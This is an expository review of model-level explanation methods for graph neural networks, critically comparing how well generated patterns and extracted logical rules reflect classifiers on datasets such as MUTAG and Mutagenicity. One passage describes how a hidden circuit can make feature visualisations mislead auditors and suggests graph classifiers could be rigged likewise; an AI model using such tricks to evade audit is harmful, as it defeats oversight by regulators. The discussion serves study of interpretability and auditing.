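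The classifier in Wang and Shen's experiment clearly responds to nitro groups. The number of these groups can't fully explain its predictions for real molecules, although Wang and Shen conclude that this is what the classifier uses. Five nitro groups contain 15 atoms, and the average molecule in MUTAG has only about 18, so few molecules can have five. Yet the classifier's test accuracy is about 95%, so it must give a high probability to many real mutagens with only a few nitro groups. Random graphs with two nitro groups averaged a probability of just 0.08, so something else in the real molecules, such as their rings, probably raises the probability.

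### Keeping the generated graph close to real ones

Wang and Shen designed GNNInterpreter to avoid unrealistic graphs without a list of chemical rules. Instead of training a generator to add edges, the method learns a probability for every possible edge, and for every element at each node. To make gradient ascent possible, it samples softened graphs in which an edge can have a value between 0 and 1. Once the probabilities have settled, it draws an ordinary graph from them. The method maximises

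$$\mathbb{E}_{G\sim P}\big[\phi_c(G)+\mu\cos(\psi(G),\bar\psi_c)\big]$$

where $P$ is the learned distribution over graphs and $\phi_c(G)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $c$, before it becomes a probability. The vector $\psi(G)$ is the classifier's internal summary of the graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average of these vectors over the training graphs in the class. The cosine is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Extra penalties keep the graph small and encourage it to be connected.

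The user sets the weight $\mu$, which controls how far the result may stray from typical graphs. The imagined nitro-counting classifier shows how much this choice can change the result. Suppose mutagens in the training data have 1.8 nitro groups on average, and replace the cosine with a simpler penalty, so that the method maximises $2n-3-\mu(n-1.8)^2$. For the same classifier, the method returns a graph with five nitro groups when $\mu$ is 0.25, four when it is 0.5, three when it is 1, and two when it is 2.

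Wang and Shen set $\mu$ to 10 for MUTAG, compared with 1 for their other datasets, but their pattern for "mutagenic" still has five nitro groups. One possible reason is that cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, so a graph that exaggerates the class's typical features may score just as well on it. The raw class score also has no upper limit, unlike a probability, so adding nitro groups keeps improving the objective until the size penalty outweighs the gain.

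Wang and Shen also ran the method on the mutagenic class without the cosine term. The generated patterns no longer contained nitro groups, but the classifier's raw score was significantly higher. Wang and Shen regard these patterns as uninformative because the patterns are so unlike real mutagens and lack the feature that marks the class.

This is good evidence that the highest-scoring graph can fail to show what matters in real data, but it also weakens Wang and Shen's own measure of success. They treat a probability near 1 as a sign that a pattern contains what the classifier uses, and they report 1.000 for their MUTAG patterns, compared with 0.986 and 0.991 for XGNN's patterns for the two classes. By that measure, the patterns without nitro groups would be at least as good.

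The cosine term alone could also have put the nitro groups there. It pulls the pattern towards the average mutagen, and mutagens in MUTAG contain nitro groups whether or not the classifier uses them. The random-graph experiment is better evidence because it changed the number of nitro groups and measured the classifier's response.

### Confirming a suspected fault

The best result in *GNNInterpreter* also comes from testing a pattern after generating it. Wang and Shen trained a classifier to recognise four small shapes with coloured nodes, each attached to a larger graph. One shape, House-X, is a house with both diagonals drawn across its square. The classifier had a test accuracy of 99.64%, but it gave a House-X probability of 1 to the pattern GNNInterpreter generated for that class, which was not a House-X.

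Wang and Shen compared the pattern with the real shape and guessed that the classifier used only the neighbours of each coloured node. For example, the orange and red nodes had to have three neighbours, and the green and blue nodes had to have four neighbours of different colours. They drew eight other shapes that satisfy this rule and attached each one to the same 5,000 graphs. The classifier labelled between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X, depending on the shape, compared with 99.8% for the real House-X.

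The fault may come from how Wang and Shen made their data. Their graphs without a complete shape contained one of the four shapes with a single edge missing. Removing an edge leaves two nodes with too few neighbours, so a classifier could do very well just by counting neighbours. The test graphs were made the same way, so the accuracy on them did not reveal the fault. Someone reading instance-level explanations of those graphs might well have seen correct House-X shapes highlighted and missed it too.

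A similar test on another shape, four nodes all connected to each other, gave a more mixed result. Wang and Shen again guessed a rule and drew seven false shapes that follow it. Six fooled the classifier in about 60% of graphs, but the seventh did so in only 2 of 5,000. The classifier therefore uses something that their rule leaves out. A generated graph can suggest what to test, but people still have to guess which of its features matter, and the guess may be partly wrong.

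### Patterns made of real fragments

A chemist needs patterns that could at least exist as molecules. *MAGE* reports that on Mutagenicity only 29.5% of XGNN's graphs and 16% of GNNInterpreter's were chemically valid. GNNInterpreter often produced disconnected pieces, and XGNN often produced impossible rings. XGNN doesn't generate bond types, so the researchers had to fill in a default, which might account for some of its invalid graphs.

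MAGE cuts real molecules into fragments such as rings. For each molecule, it learns weights for combining the fragments' vectors so that the classifier makes nearly the same prediction as for the whole molecule. Fragments that get a large weight in molecules of a class become candidates for that class. MAGE then trains a generator on molecules that the classifier assigned to the class. The generator first produces a tree that shows which fragments are neighbours. To turn the tree into a molecule, MAGE lists the ways to join neighbouring fragments, discards the chemically impossible ones, and keeps the one that the classifier scores highest.

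All of MAGE's graphs were valid on all six datasets, as expected, because the program discards invalid combinations. On Mutagenicity, their average class probability was 0.996, compared with 0.941 for XGNN and 0.924 for GNNInterpreter. GNNInterpreter did far worse on a dataset of possible HIV drugs, where its patterns for one class averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.498. That is about as large as a standard deviation can be with this average, so nearly all the probabilities must have been close to 0 or 1. More than half of the patterns offered as explanations of the class apparently did not belong to it.

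Valid molecules with high probabilities still may not show what the classifier uses. MAGE normally trains its generator both to imitate the molecules in a class and to match the classifier's behaviour. When the generator was trained only to imitate, its graphs for the two Mutagenicity classes still had average class probabilities of 0.983 and 0.989. A generator that imitates molecules labelled "mutagenic" will produce more molecules that the classifier labels "mutagenic", but it will also copy any parts that the classifier ignores. The result suggests that the high probabilities come mostly from imitation, although the test doesn't fully isolate imitation because the classifier also helps to select and join the fragments.

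*MAGE* also compares its patterns with instance-level explanations from GNNExplainer, the edge-mask method, which averaged a probability of about 0.83 on Mutagenicity. The paper presents the gap as an advantage of explaining the whole model, but MAGE would be expected to get higher probabilities because it can choose from any molecule it can build, while GNNExplainer has to pick a piece of one given molecule.

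After about nine minutes of training on Mutagenicity, MAGE can generate 1,000 molecules in roughly three seconds, while XGNN needs 54 seconds for each one. But the patterns are no quicker to check. For the mutagenic class, MAGE kept between 1,073 and 1,591 fragments, depending on a threshold, and the setting with the highest probability kept 1,206. With so many fragments, a chemist would probably look at a sample of the generated molecules. None of the generated molecules occurs in the training data, so MAGE doesn't simply copy, but the dataset also has no laboratory result for any of them.

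### What a maximum cannot reveal

Researchers have studied this problem more closely in image classifiers, where a feature visualisation is an image generated to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove that such images can't guarantee an understanding of the unit. Someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, can predict the midpoint for any other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct guess about whether the unit's value for another input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

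The proof works by finding a second network with the same extremes but very different behaviour elsewhere, much like the two classifiers that both give 0.999 to five nitro groups. It assumes inputs with continuous values, such as pixels, so it doesn't apply directly to graphs. It also rules out only a guarantee, so a particular classifier may still behave smoothly enough for its maximum to be informative. A generator that returns many different graphs gives more information than a single maximum. But a checker would need evidence that the classifier behaves smoothly enough, and the generated graphs alone don't provide it.

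Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified image network. If a generated image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through about the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the generated image's activations were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

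The same check would be easy to run on a graph classifier by comparing the vectors after each message-passing layer for generated patterns, real molecules of the same class, and real molecules of the other class. For GNNInterpreter's patterns, the earlier layers would be a better test than the end of the network, because the method already pushes their final vector towards the class average.

A dishonest developer can also make a network's visualisations misleading on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to an image network that distinguishes photographs from generated images with 99.49% accuracy. One unit in the altered network still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to something else in generated images, so its visualisation shows a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.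 They conclude that a regulator can't rely on feature visualisations to audit a network that someone else trained.

Graph classifiers could be vulnerable to the same trick. If 70% of XGNN's graphs are invalid molecules, a hidden component could detect many of them with a simple chemical check and return probabilities that lead XGNN to harmless-looking patterns. An auditor who sees only the classifier's probabilities could not easily notice this. MAGE's valid molecules would be harder for the hidden component to detect, but MAGE needs the classifier's internal vectors and a set of real molecules, which an outside auditor may not get.

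Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images, always alongside real examples, to explore a network but not to confirm what it does. The House-X study fits this advice, since the generated pattern suggested a fault and a controlled experiment confirmed it.

### Patterns that never reach the top

A search for the highest probability may also miss features that the classifier uses. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *GNNAnatomy* that such a search favours graphs that the classifier has fully learned and misses those it has only partly learned, where its confidence is lower. Suppose a classifier gives molecules with an amino group and no nitro group a probability of 0.60 for "mutagenic". It labels all of them mutagens, so the amino group matters to anyone who screens such molecules. But if the generator can reach 0.999 with nitro groups, the search won't favour amino groups.

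Running the generator several times might reveal other patterns the classifier uses. Wang and Shen suggest different random starting points, and Yuan and colleagues started from different atoms, but random restarts may keep leading to the same strong pattern. *GCFX* (2026) describes an explainer called DGX that produces a varied set of graphs and lets users add constraints. A chemist could ask for the highest-scoring graph without a nitro group, for example, but this only works for someone who already suspects that the classifier uses another pattern.

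Lu and colleagues avoid the search by counting 29 small shapes in every real graph and training a simple linear model to reproduce the classifier's probabilities, including the less confident ones, from these counts. The shapes that contribute most become the explanation. On BA-2Motifs, this method suggested that the classifier needs only a triangle to recognise a house but a five-node ring to recognise the other class. If so, it might mistake any graph with a triangle for a house.

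Their comparison with the generators is less convincing. Lu and colleagues trained new classifiers but took the competing explanations from earlier papers, which explained other classifiers. MUTAG's graphs contain no hydrogen, so an amino group is a single nitrogen atom. The new MUTAG classifier receives no information about the elements, so it can't distinguish that nitrogen from any other atom at the end of a chain. This undermines Lu and colleagues' claim that only their explanation identifies the structure of both nitro and amino groups.

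It is hard to judge a generated graph by eye. Wang and Shen's patterns for wheels and grids don't look quite like wheels and grids. Lu and colleagues count this against GNNInterpreter, but Wang and Shen see it as evidence about their classifier, which they think recognises a wheel by several triangles that share a corner. Either could be right. An experiment like the one on House-X could settle it by testing the classifier on shapes that contain such triangles but aren't wheels, but Wang and Shen don't report one for these classes.

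### Sampling realistic graphs first

Newer methods are designed to stay close to real data. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) introduces DiGNNExplainer, for graphs with several types of node. It trains a generator to produce graphs that resemble the training data, runs the classifier on them, and returns the one with the highest probability for the class. For the nitro-counting classifier, a perfect generator would return a molecule with two nitro groups and a probability of 0.73. That molecule describes the class in real data much better, but users would no longer see a warning about TNT.

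Choosing the highest-scoring sample can also lead to an atypical graph again. Suppose the generator makes a mistake in one graph out of a thousand and adds a third nitro group. The chance of getting at least one such graph is about 10% in 100 samples. In 10,000 samples it is almost certain, and the method will choose that graph because it scores 0.95. A more thorough search would therefore give a less typical pattern, so a user should look at a range of high-scoring samples, not only the top one.

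Generated graphs can be compared with real ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that feature visualisations explain an image network's behaviour no better than looking at samples of the data. For molecules, the equivalent is to sort the training set by the classifier's probability and look at the top few. This takes seconds, and every molecule is real. To be useful, a generator has to reveal something that this list doesn't, as it did for House-X.

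Another approach generates small changes instead of ideal examples. *GCFX* applies counterfactual explanation to the whole model and names GCFExplainer as the only earlier method to do so. For the nitro-counting classifier, removing one nitro group from a molecule with two lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and changes the class. This shows where the classifier's prediction changes for real molecules, which the graph with five nitro groups does not. *GCFX* acknowledges that accurate, high-quality counterfactuals are still hard to generate. The altered molecule also has to be realistic for the comparison to mean much.

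## Do rules extracted from a classifier hold on real graphs?

A logical rule can describe some classes that a single generated graph can't. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, built an artificial dataset called BAMultiShapes with classes of this kind. Each of its 1,000 graphs may contain a house, a wheel or a grid. Graphs with exactly two of these shapes belong to class 1, and graphs with none, one or all three belong to class 0. A picture of a typical class 1 graph would show two shapes, but not that adding the third changes the class. A rule can include this:

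$$(\text{house}\wedge\text{wheel}\wedge\neg\text{grid})\vee(\text{house}\wedge\text{grid}\wedge\neg\text{wheel})\vee(\text{wheel}\wedge\text{grid}\wedge\neg\text{house})\;\Rightarrow\;\text{class 1}$$

The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". "House" is a concept, a statement that is true or false of any graph. Each bracketed expression is a clause, and the rule predicts class 1 if at least one clause is true.

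A rule like this makes a prediction for every graph, so anyone can count how often it agrees with the classifier. But this first requires a definite test for whether a graph contains a house, and researchers disagree about what that test should be.

### Rules from neurons and from single explanations

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, looked for concepts inside the network. Their method, which later papers call GCNeuron, treats each entry in the nodes' final vectors as a neuron. The user supplies simple concepts such as "is a carbon" or "is next to an oxygen". For each neuron, the method searches combinations of these concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", for the one that best overlaps with the nodes where the neuron is active. In a classifier trained on MUTAG, a dataset of 188 nitro compounds,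 one neuron matched carbon rings and another matched NO₂ groups. To explain a class, GCNeuron lists the descriptions of all neurons with a positive weight for that class.

This list isn't a complete rule, because it doesn't show which combinations of neurons are enough for the classifier to predict the class. In IMDB-Binary, a set of networks of actors who appeared together, the classes are action and romance films. One neuron responds to actors with at most seven connections and strongly indicates action, while another responds to actors with at most five and strongly indicates romance. An actor with four connections fits both descriptions, so a reader can't tell from them which class the classifier would predict.

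GLGExplainer, by Azzolin and colleagues, first runs PGExplainer, an instance-level method, on every graph and splits each explanation into connected pieces. A second graph neural network turns the pieces into vectors, and training groups these vectors around a few learned prototypes. A small logic network then learns a formula that describes which combinations of prototypes go with each of the classifier's predictions.

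The formulas for Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules, use only two prototypes, $P_0$ and $P_1$. The formula for one class is $P_1\vee(P_0\wedge P_1)$ and the formula for the other is $P_0$. Azzolin and colleagues leave out negated concepts when they print a formula, so the second formula means "$P_0$ and not $P_1$". Together, the formulas classify a molecule by whether it contains $P_1$, except when it contains neither prototype. They matched the true labels of 83% of the test molecules.

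"$P_1$ is present" means only that PGExplainer highlighted a piece whose vector was closest to prototype 1, not that the molecule contains a particular subgraph. If PGExplainer doesn't highlight a group that the classifier uses, the formula can't include it. The pieces near one prototype may also look quite different from each other. GraphOracle, the classifier with built-in patterns, has a similar weakness, because two vectors can be close even when the graphs share little structure.

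In *GraphTrail*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing each prototype with the closest real subgraph and counting the concept as present only if a graph contained that subgraph. GLGExplainer's agreement with the classifier fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 57% to 49% on NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds labelled by anticancer activity. On BAMultiShapes it fell from 48% to zero. Guessing would do better than zero, so presumably every test graph satisfied the formulas for both classes or for neither.

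Armgaan and colleagues could not reproduce the original results for GLGExplainer. They attribute this partly to test data that had leaked into the training data for Mutagenicity.

### Computation trees

Armgaan and colleagues instead propose GraphTrail, which uses computation trees rather than an instance-level explainer. A node's computation tree has the node at its root, its neighbours as the first level of branches, their neighbours as the next, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. The tree contains all the information that message passing can carry to the node, so the node's final vector depends only on this tree. A molecule with 30 atoms has at most 30 different trees but can have billions of subgraphs.

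To decide which trees matter, GraphTrail estimates their Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide the credit for a result among the members of a team. The method chooses a subset of trees, pools only the nodes that have those trees, and measures how well the classifier then predicts the true classes. A tree's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it to a subset. The highest-ranked trees become the concepts. A search for short formulas then minimises

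$$\text{number of disagreements with the classifier}+\alpha\times\text{length of the formula}$$

The resulting formulas agreed with the classifier on 72% of test graphs in both Mutagenicity and NCI1, 82% in MUTAG and 87% in BAMultiShapes. On most datasets, agreement stopped rising once the search included about 50 trees.

A chemist can't easily read a computation tree, so GraphTrail shows the most common neighbourhood that produces it, though others may produce the same tree. In MUTAG, which leaves out hydrogen, the carbon opposite the nitro group in nitrobenzene has two carbon neighbours, each of which has two carbon neighbours. The middle carbon in a straight chain of five has the same two-level tree, so a two-layer network gives both atoms the same vector. But a chemist who sees a ring in the explanation will think the ring matters.

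Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that swapping the subgraphs in a formula for others with the same trees would not change how often the formula agrees with the classifier. They see a conflict between making explanations readable and making them reflect how the network computes.

Their formulas also can't express counts. They can require a nitro group but not two of them, so they may poorly fit a classifier that counts groups. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, 2024) extracts decision trees in a logic that can express counts, such as "at least two neighbours of this kind". When that logic could express the true definition of the classes, the extracted trees were more accurate than the network. That is useful for prediction, but a more accurate tree must disagree with the network on some graphs that the network gets wrong, and those are the cases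 a person checking the network most wants to see.

### LogicXGNN, from five graphs to one rule

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep each concept tied to real subgraphs from the start. The paper illustrates the method with five small graphs. Each node has a type, A or B, and a degree, its number of neighbours. A network with one message-passing layer turns each node into a vector of two numbers and classifies all five graphs correctly.

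LogicXGNN begins with the shape of each node's neighbourhood. For a one-layer network, the neighbourhood includes only the node and its direct neighbours. Weisfeiler–Lehman hashing turns the shape into a short code such as "cde85e", ignoring the node types. Neighbourhoods with the same shape always get the same code.

The code doesn't show how the network responds to the node, so LogicXGNN adds that information separately. It trains a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests, to reproduce the classifier's predictions from the pooled vectors of whole graphs. In the example, the tree needs only one test, which is whether a particular entry is at least 0.18. LogicXGNN then applies the same test to that entry in every node's own vector and records 1 for yes and 0 for no.

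A code and an answer together make a predicate, which LogicXGNN uses as a concept. The five graphs produce six predicates, $p_1$ to $p_6$. $p_5$ and $p_6$ share the code "83c89e" but have different answers. A graph has a predicate if at least one of its nodes does. The first graph has $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$, so LogicXGNN stores it as the row (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

A second decision tree learns to predict the class from these rows. It needs only $p_3$. Graphs with $p_3$ belong to class 1, and graphs without it belong to class 0.

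The last step is grounding, which translates predicates back into features of the graph. The code in $p_3$ stands for a node with two edges, and no other predicate has that code. The final rule is therefore

$$\exists v:\ \mathrm{degree}(v)=2\;\Rightarrow\;\text{class 1},\qquad \forall v:\ \mathrm{degree}(v)\neq 2\;\Rightarrow\;\text{class 0}$$

In words, a graph belongs to class 1 if it has a node of degree 2, and to class 0 if it has none.

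Grounding requires an extra step when two predicates have the same code. Both $p_1$ and $p_2$ have "cde85e", so a further decision tree compares the features of their nodes and separates them by the central node, which has type A in $p_1$ and type B in $p_2$. In larger neighbourhoods, LogicXGNN groups nodes that are interchangeable by symmetry and describes each group. A grounding rule for a molecule might require one group to contain exactly one oxygen.

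The final rule in the example is more general than the five graphs justify. The predicate $p_3$ requires both a neighbourhood with the right shape and an entry of at least 0.18. In these graphs, every node with that shape reaches the threshold. But a new graph might have a node of degree 2 that falls below it. Then $p_3$ would be false, but the readable rule would still predict class 1.

The threshold also changes meaning when LogicXGNN applies it to single nodes. If one node in a graph of ten has an entry of 0.9 and the others have 0, the average is 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.18, but that one node is above it. The predicates record only whether such a node exists, so the second decision tree has to recover from other predicates what the average would have shown directly.

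LogicXGNN also learns its rules only from training graphs that the network classified correctly, which matters more for anyone looking for faults. If the network makes a systematic mistake on some kind of molecule, the rules may not include the reason for it.

### Reading the rules

On real data, the rules are longer but still manageable. For Mutagenicity, LogicXGNN can classify a molecule with three questions, starting with whether it has $p_2$. Without $p_2$, the rule predicts "mutagenic" if the molecule has $p_{20}$ but not $p_{66}$. With $p_2$, the rule predicts "mutagenic" if the molecule has both $p_{38}$ and $p_{17}$, or neither $p_{38}$ nor $p_{64}$.

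The rule uses only six predicates, but each has its own grounding rules and several example subgraphs. It also depends on the absence of some predicates, which an explanation made only of typical patterns would not show.

The rules for BAMultiShapes are harder to follow. Geng and colleagues say that at a depth of five questions, one combination, $p_{280}\wedge p_{113}$, corresponds to a wheel and a grid. But two clauses in the rule they print for class 1 differ only in that one requires $p_{113}$ and the other requires its absence, so $p_{113}$ makes no difference there. They also give the true definition of class 1 as any two of the three shapes, without excluding graphs that contain all three.

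LogicXGNN reportedly recovers the complete definition at a depth of ten. Even if it does, that isn't evidence that the rule is faithful, because an explainer should also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was right about only 80.5% of the graphs, so a rule identical to the true definition would agree with it 80.5% of the time.

### Where to measure fidelity

Armgaan and colleagues measure GraphTrail's fidelity on computation trees. Geng and colleagues object that users never see those trees. They argue that researchers should test the subgraphs that the explanation actually shows. Their measure, data-grounded fidelity, is

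$$\mathrm{Fid}_D=\frac{\sum_{G} w_{f(G)}\,\mathbb{1}[r(G)=f(G)]}{\sum_{G} w_{f(G)}}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the rule's prediction $r(G)$ matches the classifier's prediction $f(G)$, and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ stop the larger class from dominating the score. If a graph satisfies the rules for both classes, or for neither, the prediction counts as wrong.

Suppose a rule labels a molecule mutagenic if it contains both a nitro group and a six-carbon ring. A program searches each molecule for the two subgraphs. If it finds only the ring, the rule does not label the molecule mutagenic, however close the molecule's vector is to those of molecules that contain both.

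Geng and colleagues ran all three methods on five datasets. BBBP contains 2,050 molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood. The table gives fidelity in percent, first on concepts, as the earlier methods measure it, and then on subgraphs in real graphs.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, real graphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, real graphs | LogicXGNN, real graphs |
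|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.50 | 31.09 | 84.67 | 79.82 | 82.67 |
| BBBP | 52.50 | no rules | 97.17 | 50.00 | 85.32 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.16 | 38.98 | 73.90 | 65.93 | 81.36 |
| NCI1 | 58.09 | 9.61 | 68.70 | 60.04 | 73.81 |
| IMDB-Binary | 53.50 | 0.00 | 66.67 | 35.35 | 74.16 |

GraphTrail's drop from 97.17% to 50.00% on BBBP is the strongest evidence for the objection. None of its subgraphs for that dataset was chemically valid, so no real molecule could contain them, yet a user would have seen them alongside a fidelity of 97%. GraphTrail produces a rule for only one class and assigns every graph that doesn't match it to the other class. A rule that never applies therefore puts all molecules in one class, which gives exactly 50% when both classes have equal weight.

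The evidence on Mutagenicity is weaker than Geng and colleagues suggest. Their introduction states that GraphTrail reaches 66% in its concept space on this dataset, and that none of its subgraphs is chemically valid or occurs in the data. But their own results give 73.90% in concept space and 65.93% on real graphs, and they count 61.9% of GraphTrail's subgraphs as valid. The dataset with no valid subgraphs is BBBP. GraphTrail's original paper reports 72% for Mutagenicity, close to their 73.90%.

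Many of the invalid subgraphs come from a programming error. When GraphTrail converts a tree back into a subgraph, its code combines two versions of the tree as if both listed their nodes in the same order. They don't always, so an atom can end up in the wrong place. A comment in the code marks this assumption as incorrect. According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the error but argued that it doesn't affect fidelity, which they compute on the trees.

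That defence is right about the formula but doesn't help the user, because a chemist can only check the pictures, and these may show something else even when the formula matches the classifier's predictions well. Still, a drawing error doesn't prove that rules over computation trees are a bad idea. Geng and colleagues don't report scores for a corrected version, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

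Geng and colleagues are also competitors, and their comparison favours LogicXGNN in at least one way. The program counts a concept from the other two methods as present only if it finds the exact subgraph, but it also counts a LogicXGNN concept if a neighbourhood has the right shape and satisfies the learned grounding rule. This is defensible because LogicXGNN shows users its grounding rules too, but its pictured subgraphs alone would probably score lower than 81.36%. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths, which may overstate its performance if they chose the depth using the test graphs.

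They took some care to be fair, using the original code and recommended settings and consulting the developers of both earlier methods. Armgaan and colleagues had already found that GLGExplainer does worse on real subgraphs, but their main results don't include the same test for GraphTrail.

A high fidelity score can also be uninformative. LogicXGNN's fidelity on BAMultiShapes was 100% with two other network designs, but those networks were only 47.5% accurate, probably because they put every graph in the same class. If so, a rule that always predicts that class would also score 100%.

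LogicXGNN's rules also change less than those of GLGExplainer and GraphTrail when the network is retrained. Across three runs on Mutagenicity, with about five or six concepts per class, 67% of LogicXGNN's subgraphs appeared every time, compared with 40% for GLGExplainer and 37.5% for GraphTrail. This stability matters for anyone who has to approve each new version, though an auditor would still have to recheck about a third of the subgraphs.

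### Applying the same rules to a single graph

A class rule could also explain individual decisions if it showed how much each clause contributed. TreeX, which Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, is designed to do this. It keeps the trained message-passing layers and the final classification layers but replaces the pooling step between them.

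TreeX clusters the node vectors within each training graph and links each cluster to the edges around its nodes. It then groups these clusters across all training graphs into a shared set of concepts. For each class, it learns rules whose requirements must all hold, though each requirement may be met in more than one way. A hypothetical rule is "(a nitro group or an amino group) and a carbon ring and no chlorine".

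Every rule $r$ gets a vector $e_r$, which TreeX computes from the vectors of its concepts. For a particular graph, $z_r$ measures how strongly the rule applies, and a learned weight $w_r$ shows how much the rule matters in general. TreeX adds up the results and passes them to the original final layers $\phi$:

$$\hat o=\phi\Big(\sum_r w_r z_r e_r\Big)$$

The output $\hat o$ contains a score for each class. TreeX adjusts the weights so that these scores match the original network's as closely as possible.

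To explain one prediction, TreeX lists the rules that apply to the graph and marks the subgraphs that activated them. It then removes one rule at a time and measures how the class scores change. Lu and colleagues found that removing the most important rules usually lowered the predicted class's score and raised the other classes' scores. A bank could in principle approve the full list of rules before release, then use the same list to tell an applicant which rules led to her refusal.

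But this test removes a rule from TreeX's copy of the classifier, not from the classifier itself, so it is only informative if the copy is accurate. On BA-2Motifs, the artificial set with two planted shapes, the copy's probabilities differed from the classifier's by 2.8 percentage points on average. On Mutagenicity, the average difference was 20.7 points, and the copy predicted a different class for about one molecule in five. For those molecules, TreeX would explain a decision the classifier didn't make. The bank should at least check that the two predictions match before it sends an explanation.

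TreeX agreed with its classifier on 80.38% of the Mutagenicity test molecules, compared with 81.36% for LogicXGNN, and on 89.00% of BAMultiShapes, compared with 82.67%. These differences don't show which method is better, because Lu and colleagues copied the LogicXGNN scores from the earlier paper, and those scores weight the classes while their own don't. They call the two measures equivalent, but TreeX checks for a concept by comparing vectors, the kind of test Geng and colleagues object to, instead of searching for a subgraph. TreeX is clearly faster, taking about 30 seconds on Mutagenicity compared with about ten minutes for LogicXGNN.

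### What can be proved

All these scores come from samples. LogicXGNN's 81.36% on Mutagenicity was measured on test sets of about 867 molecules, so sampling error alone is nearly three points either way. The score also applies only to molecules like those in the dataset. Soundness is a much stronger requirement than a high score on a sample. A rule such as "if a graph contains this pattern, the classifier predicts class $c$" is sound if it holds for every graph it is meant to cover.

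*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives an exact guarantee for Simple Graph Convolution, a very simple network that classifies individual nodes. A typical input is a citation network in which each node is a document and its features are the words it contains. Simple Graph Convolution has no non-linear functions between its layers, so the score of each class is a sum in which every word in the document or a nearby document adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

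An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the prediction whatever happens to the other inputs, and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. Suppose a document contains four words that contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2 points to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 7. To test whether the second word is enough, Cavalcante and Rocha assume the worst about the others. The words worth 5 and 1 disappear and the word worth −2 stays, which leaves a lead of $3-2=1$. The predicted class is still ahead, so the second word guarantees the prediction by itself.

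The first word alone is also enough, with a lead of $5-2=3$. The method removes words one at a time in a fixed order, so the order determines which explanation it returns. A proof that one word is enough doesn't show that it is the only reason. Similarly, an applicant with two separate grounds for refusal might be told either one.

The guarantee holds only if the network is a Simple Graph Convolution, every feature is either present or absent, and the links between documents stay the same. It also covers only the removal of words already there. If someone added a new word worth −4, the lead of 1 would become −3 and the prediction would change.

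Cavalcante and Rocha then combine the explanations of many nodes into rules for each class, but the guarantee does not extend to these rules. A decision tree learns them from statements such as "this word appears in the node's explanation, in a document two links away". Cavalcante and Rocha report fidelity up to 30.2% higher than LogicXGNN's, with up to 83.8% fewer rules, but these are again measured results. The method is also circular, because it needs the classifier's prediction for a node before it can compute the explanation that the rule uses. Some of the rules' agreement with the classifier may come from this, since the words in an explanation are chosen to support the prediction.

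For many graph classifiers, a simple argument shows that a rule of the form "contains this pattern" can't be sound for all graphs. Suppose the classifier averages the node vectors, as LogicXGNN's default network does. Take any pattern $P$ and any graph $H$ that the classifier firmly assigns to another class. Put $n$ copies of $H$ beside $P$, with no edges between them. Message passing can't cross the gaps, so the vector for the whole graph is

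$$h=\frac{|P|\,h_P+n|H|\,h_H}{|P|+n|H|}$$

where $|P|$ and $|H|$ are numbers of nodes, and $h_P$ and $h_H$ are the average vectors of each part. As $n$ grows, $h$ approaches $h_H$, and the classifier eventually makes the same prediction as for $H$. For example, suppose $P$ and $H$ each have ten atoms, with average scores of 3 and −1, and the classifier predicts "mutagenic" when the overall average is above zero. Four copies of $H$ bring the average down to −0.2, although the pattern is still there.

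This argument requires graphs of unlimited size that may consist of separate pieces. A real molecule is usually one connected piece of limited size, so the rule could still hold for every compound a chemist would test. Checking every case to prove this is rarely practical. With 18 atoms, about the average in MUTAG, there are 153 pairs of atoms and more than $10^{46}$ ways to place bonds between them. Most of these arrangements are chemically impossible and many are duplicates, but too many would remain to test individually.

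A rule is easy to prove sound if the network predicts the class when a single score passes a threshold, and adding atoms or bonds can never lower that score. The score can never fall if the features and learned weights are never negative, each layer combines neighbours by a sum or maximum, pooling does the same, and the non-linear functions never decrease. If the rule's pattern passes the threshold by itself, every graph that contains it must pass too, so one run of the classifier on the pattern proves the rule for graphs of any size.

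Such a network, however, can't treat anything as evidence against the class, so it could never learn the classes in BAMultiShapes, where adding a third shape changes the correct prediction from class 1 back to class 0.

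## Can a few patterns stand for a whole class? The example of mutagenicity

Toxicologists used rules of the form "contains this pattern" long before anyone extracted such rules from a graph neural network. They call the pattern a structural alert, which *In silico toxicology* defines as a common substructure that can be linked to a certain type of toxicity. Their experience with mutagenicity gives a rough idea of how many patterns a class needs and how often a good pattern is wrong.

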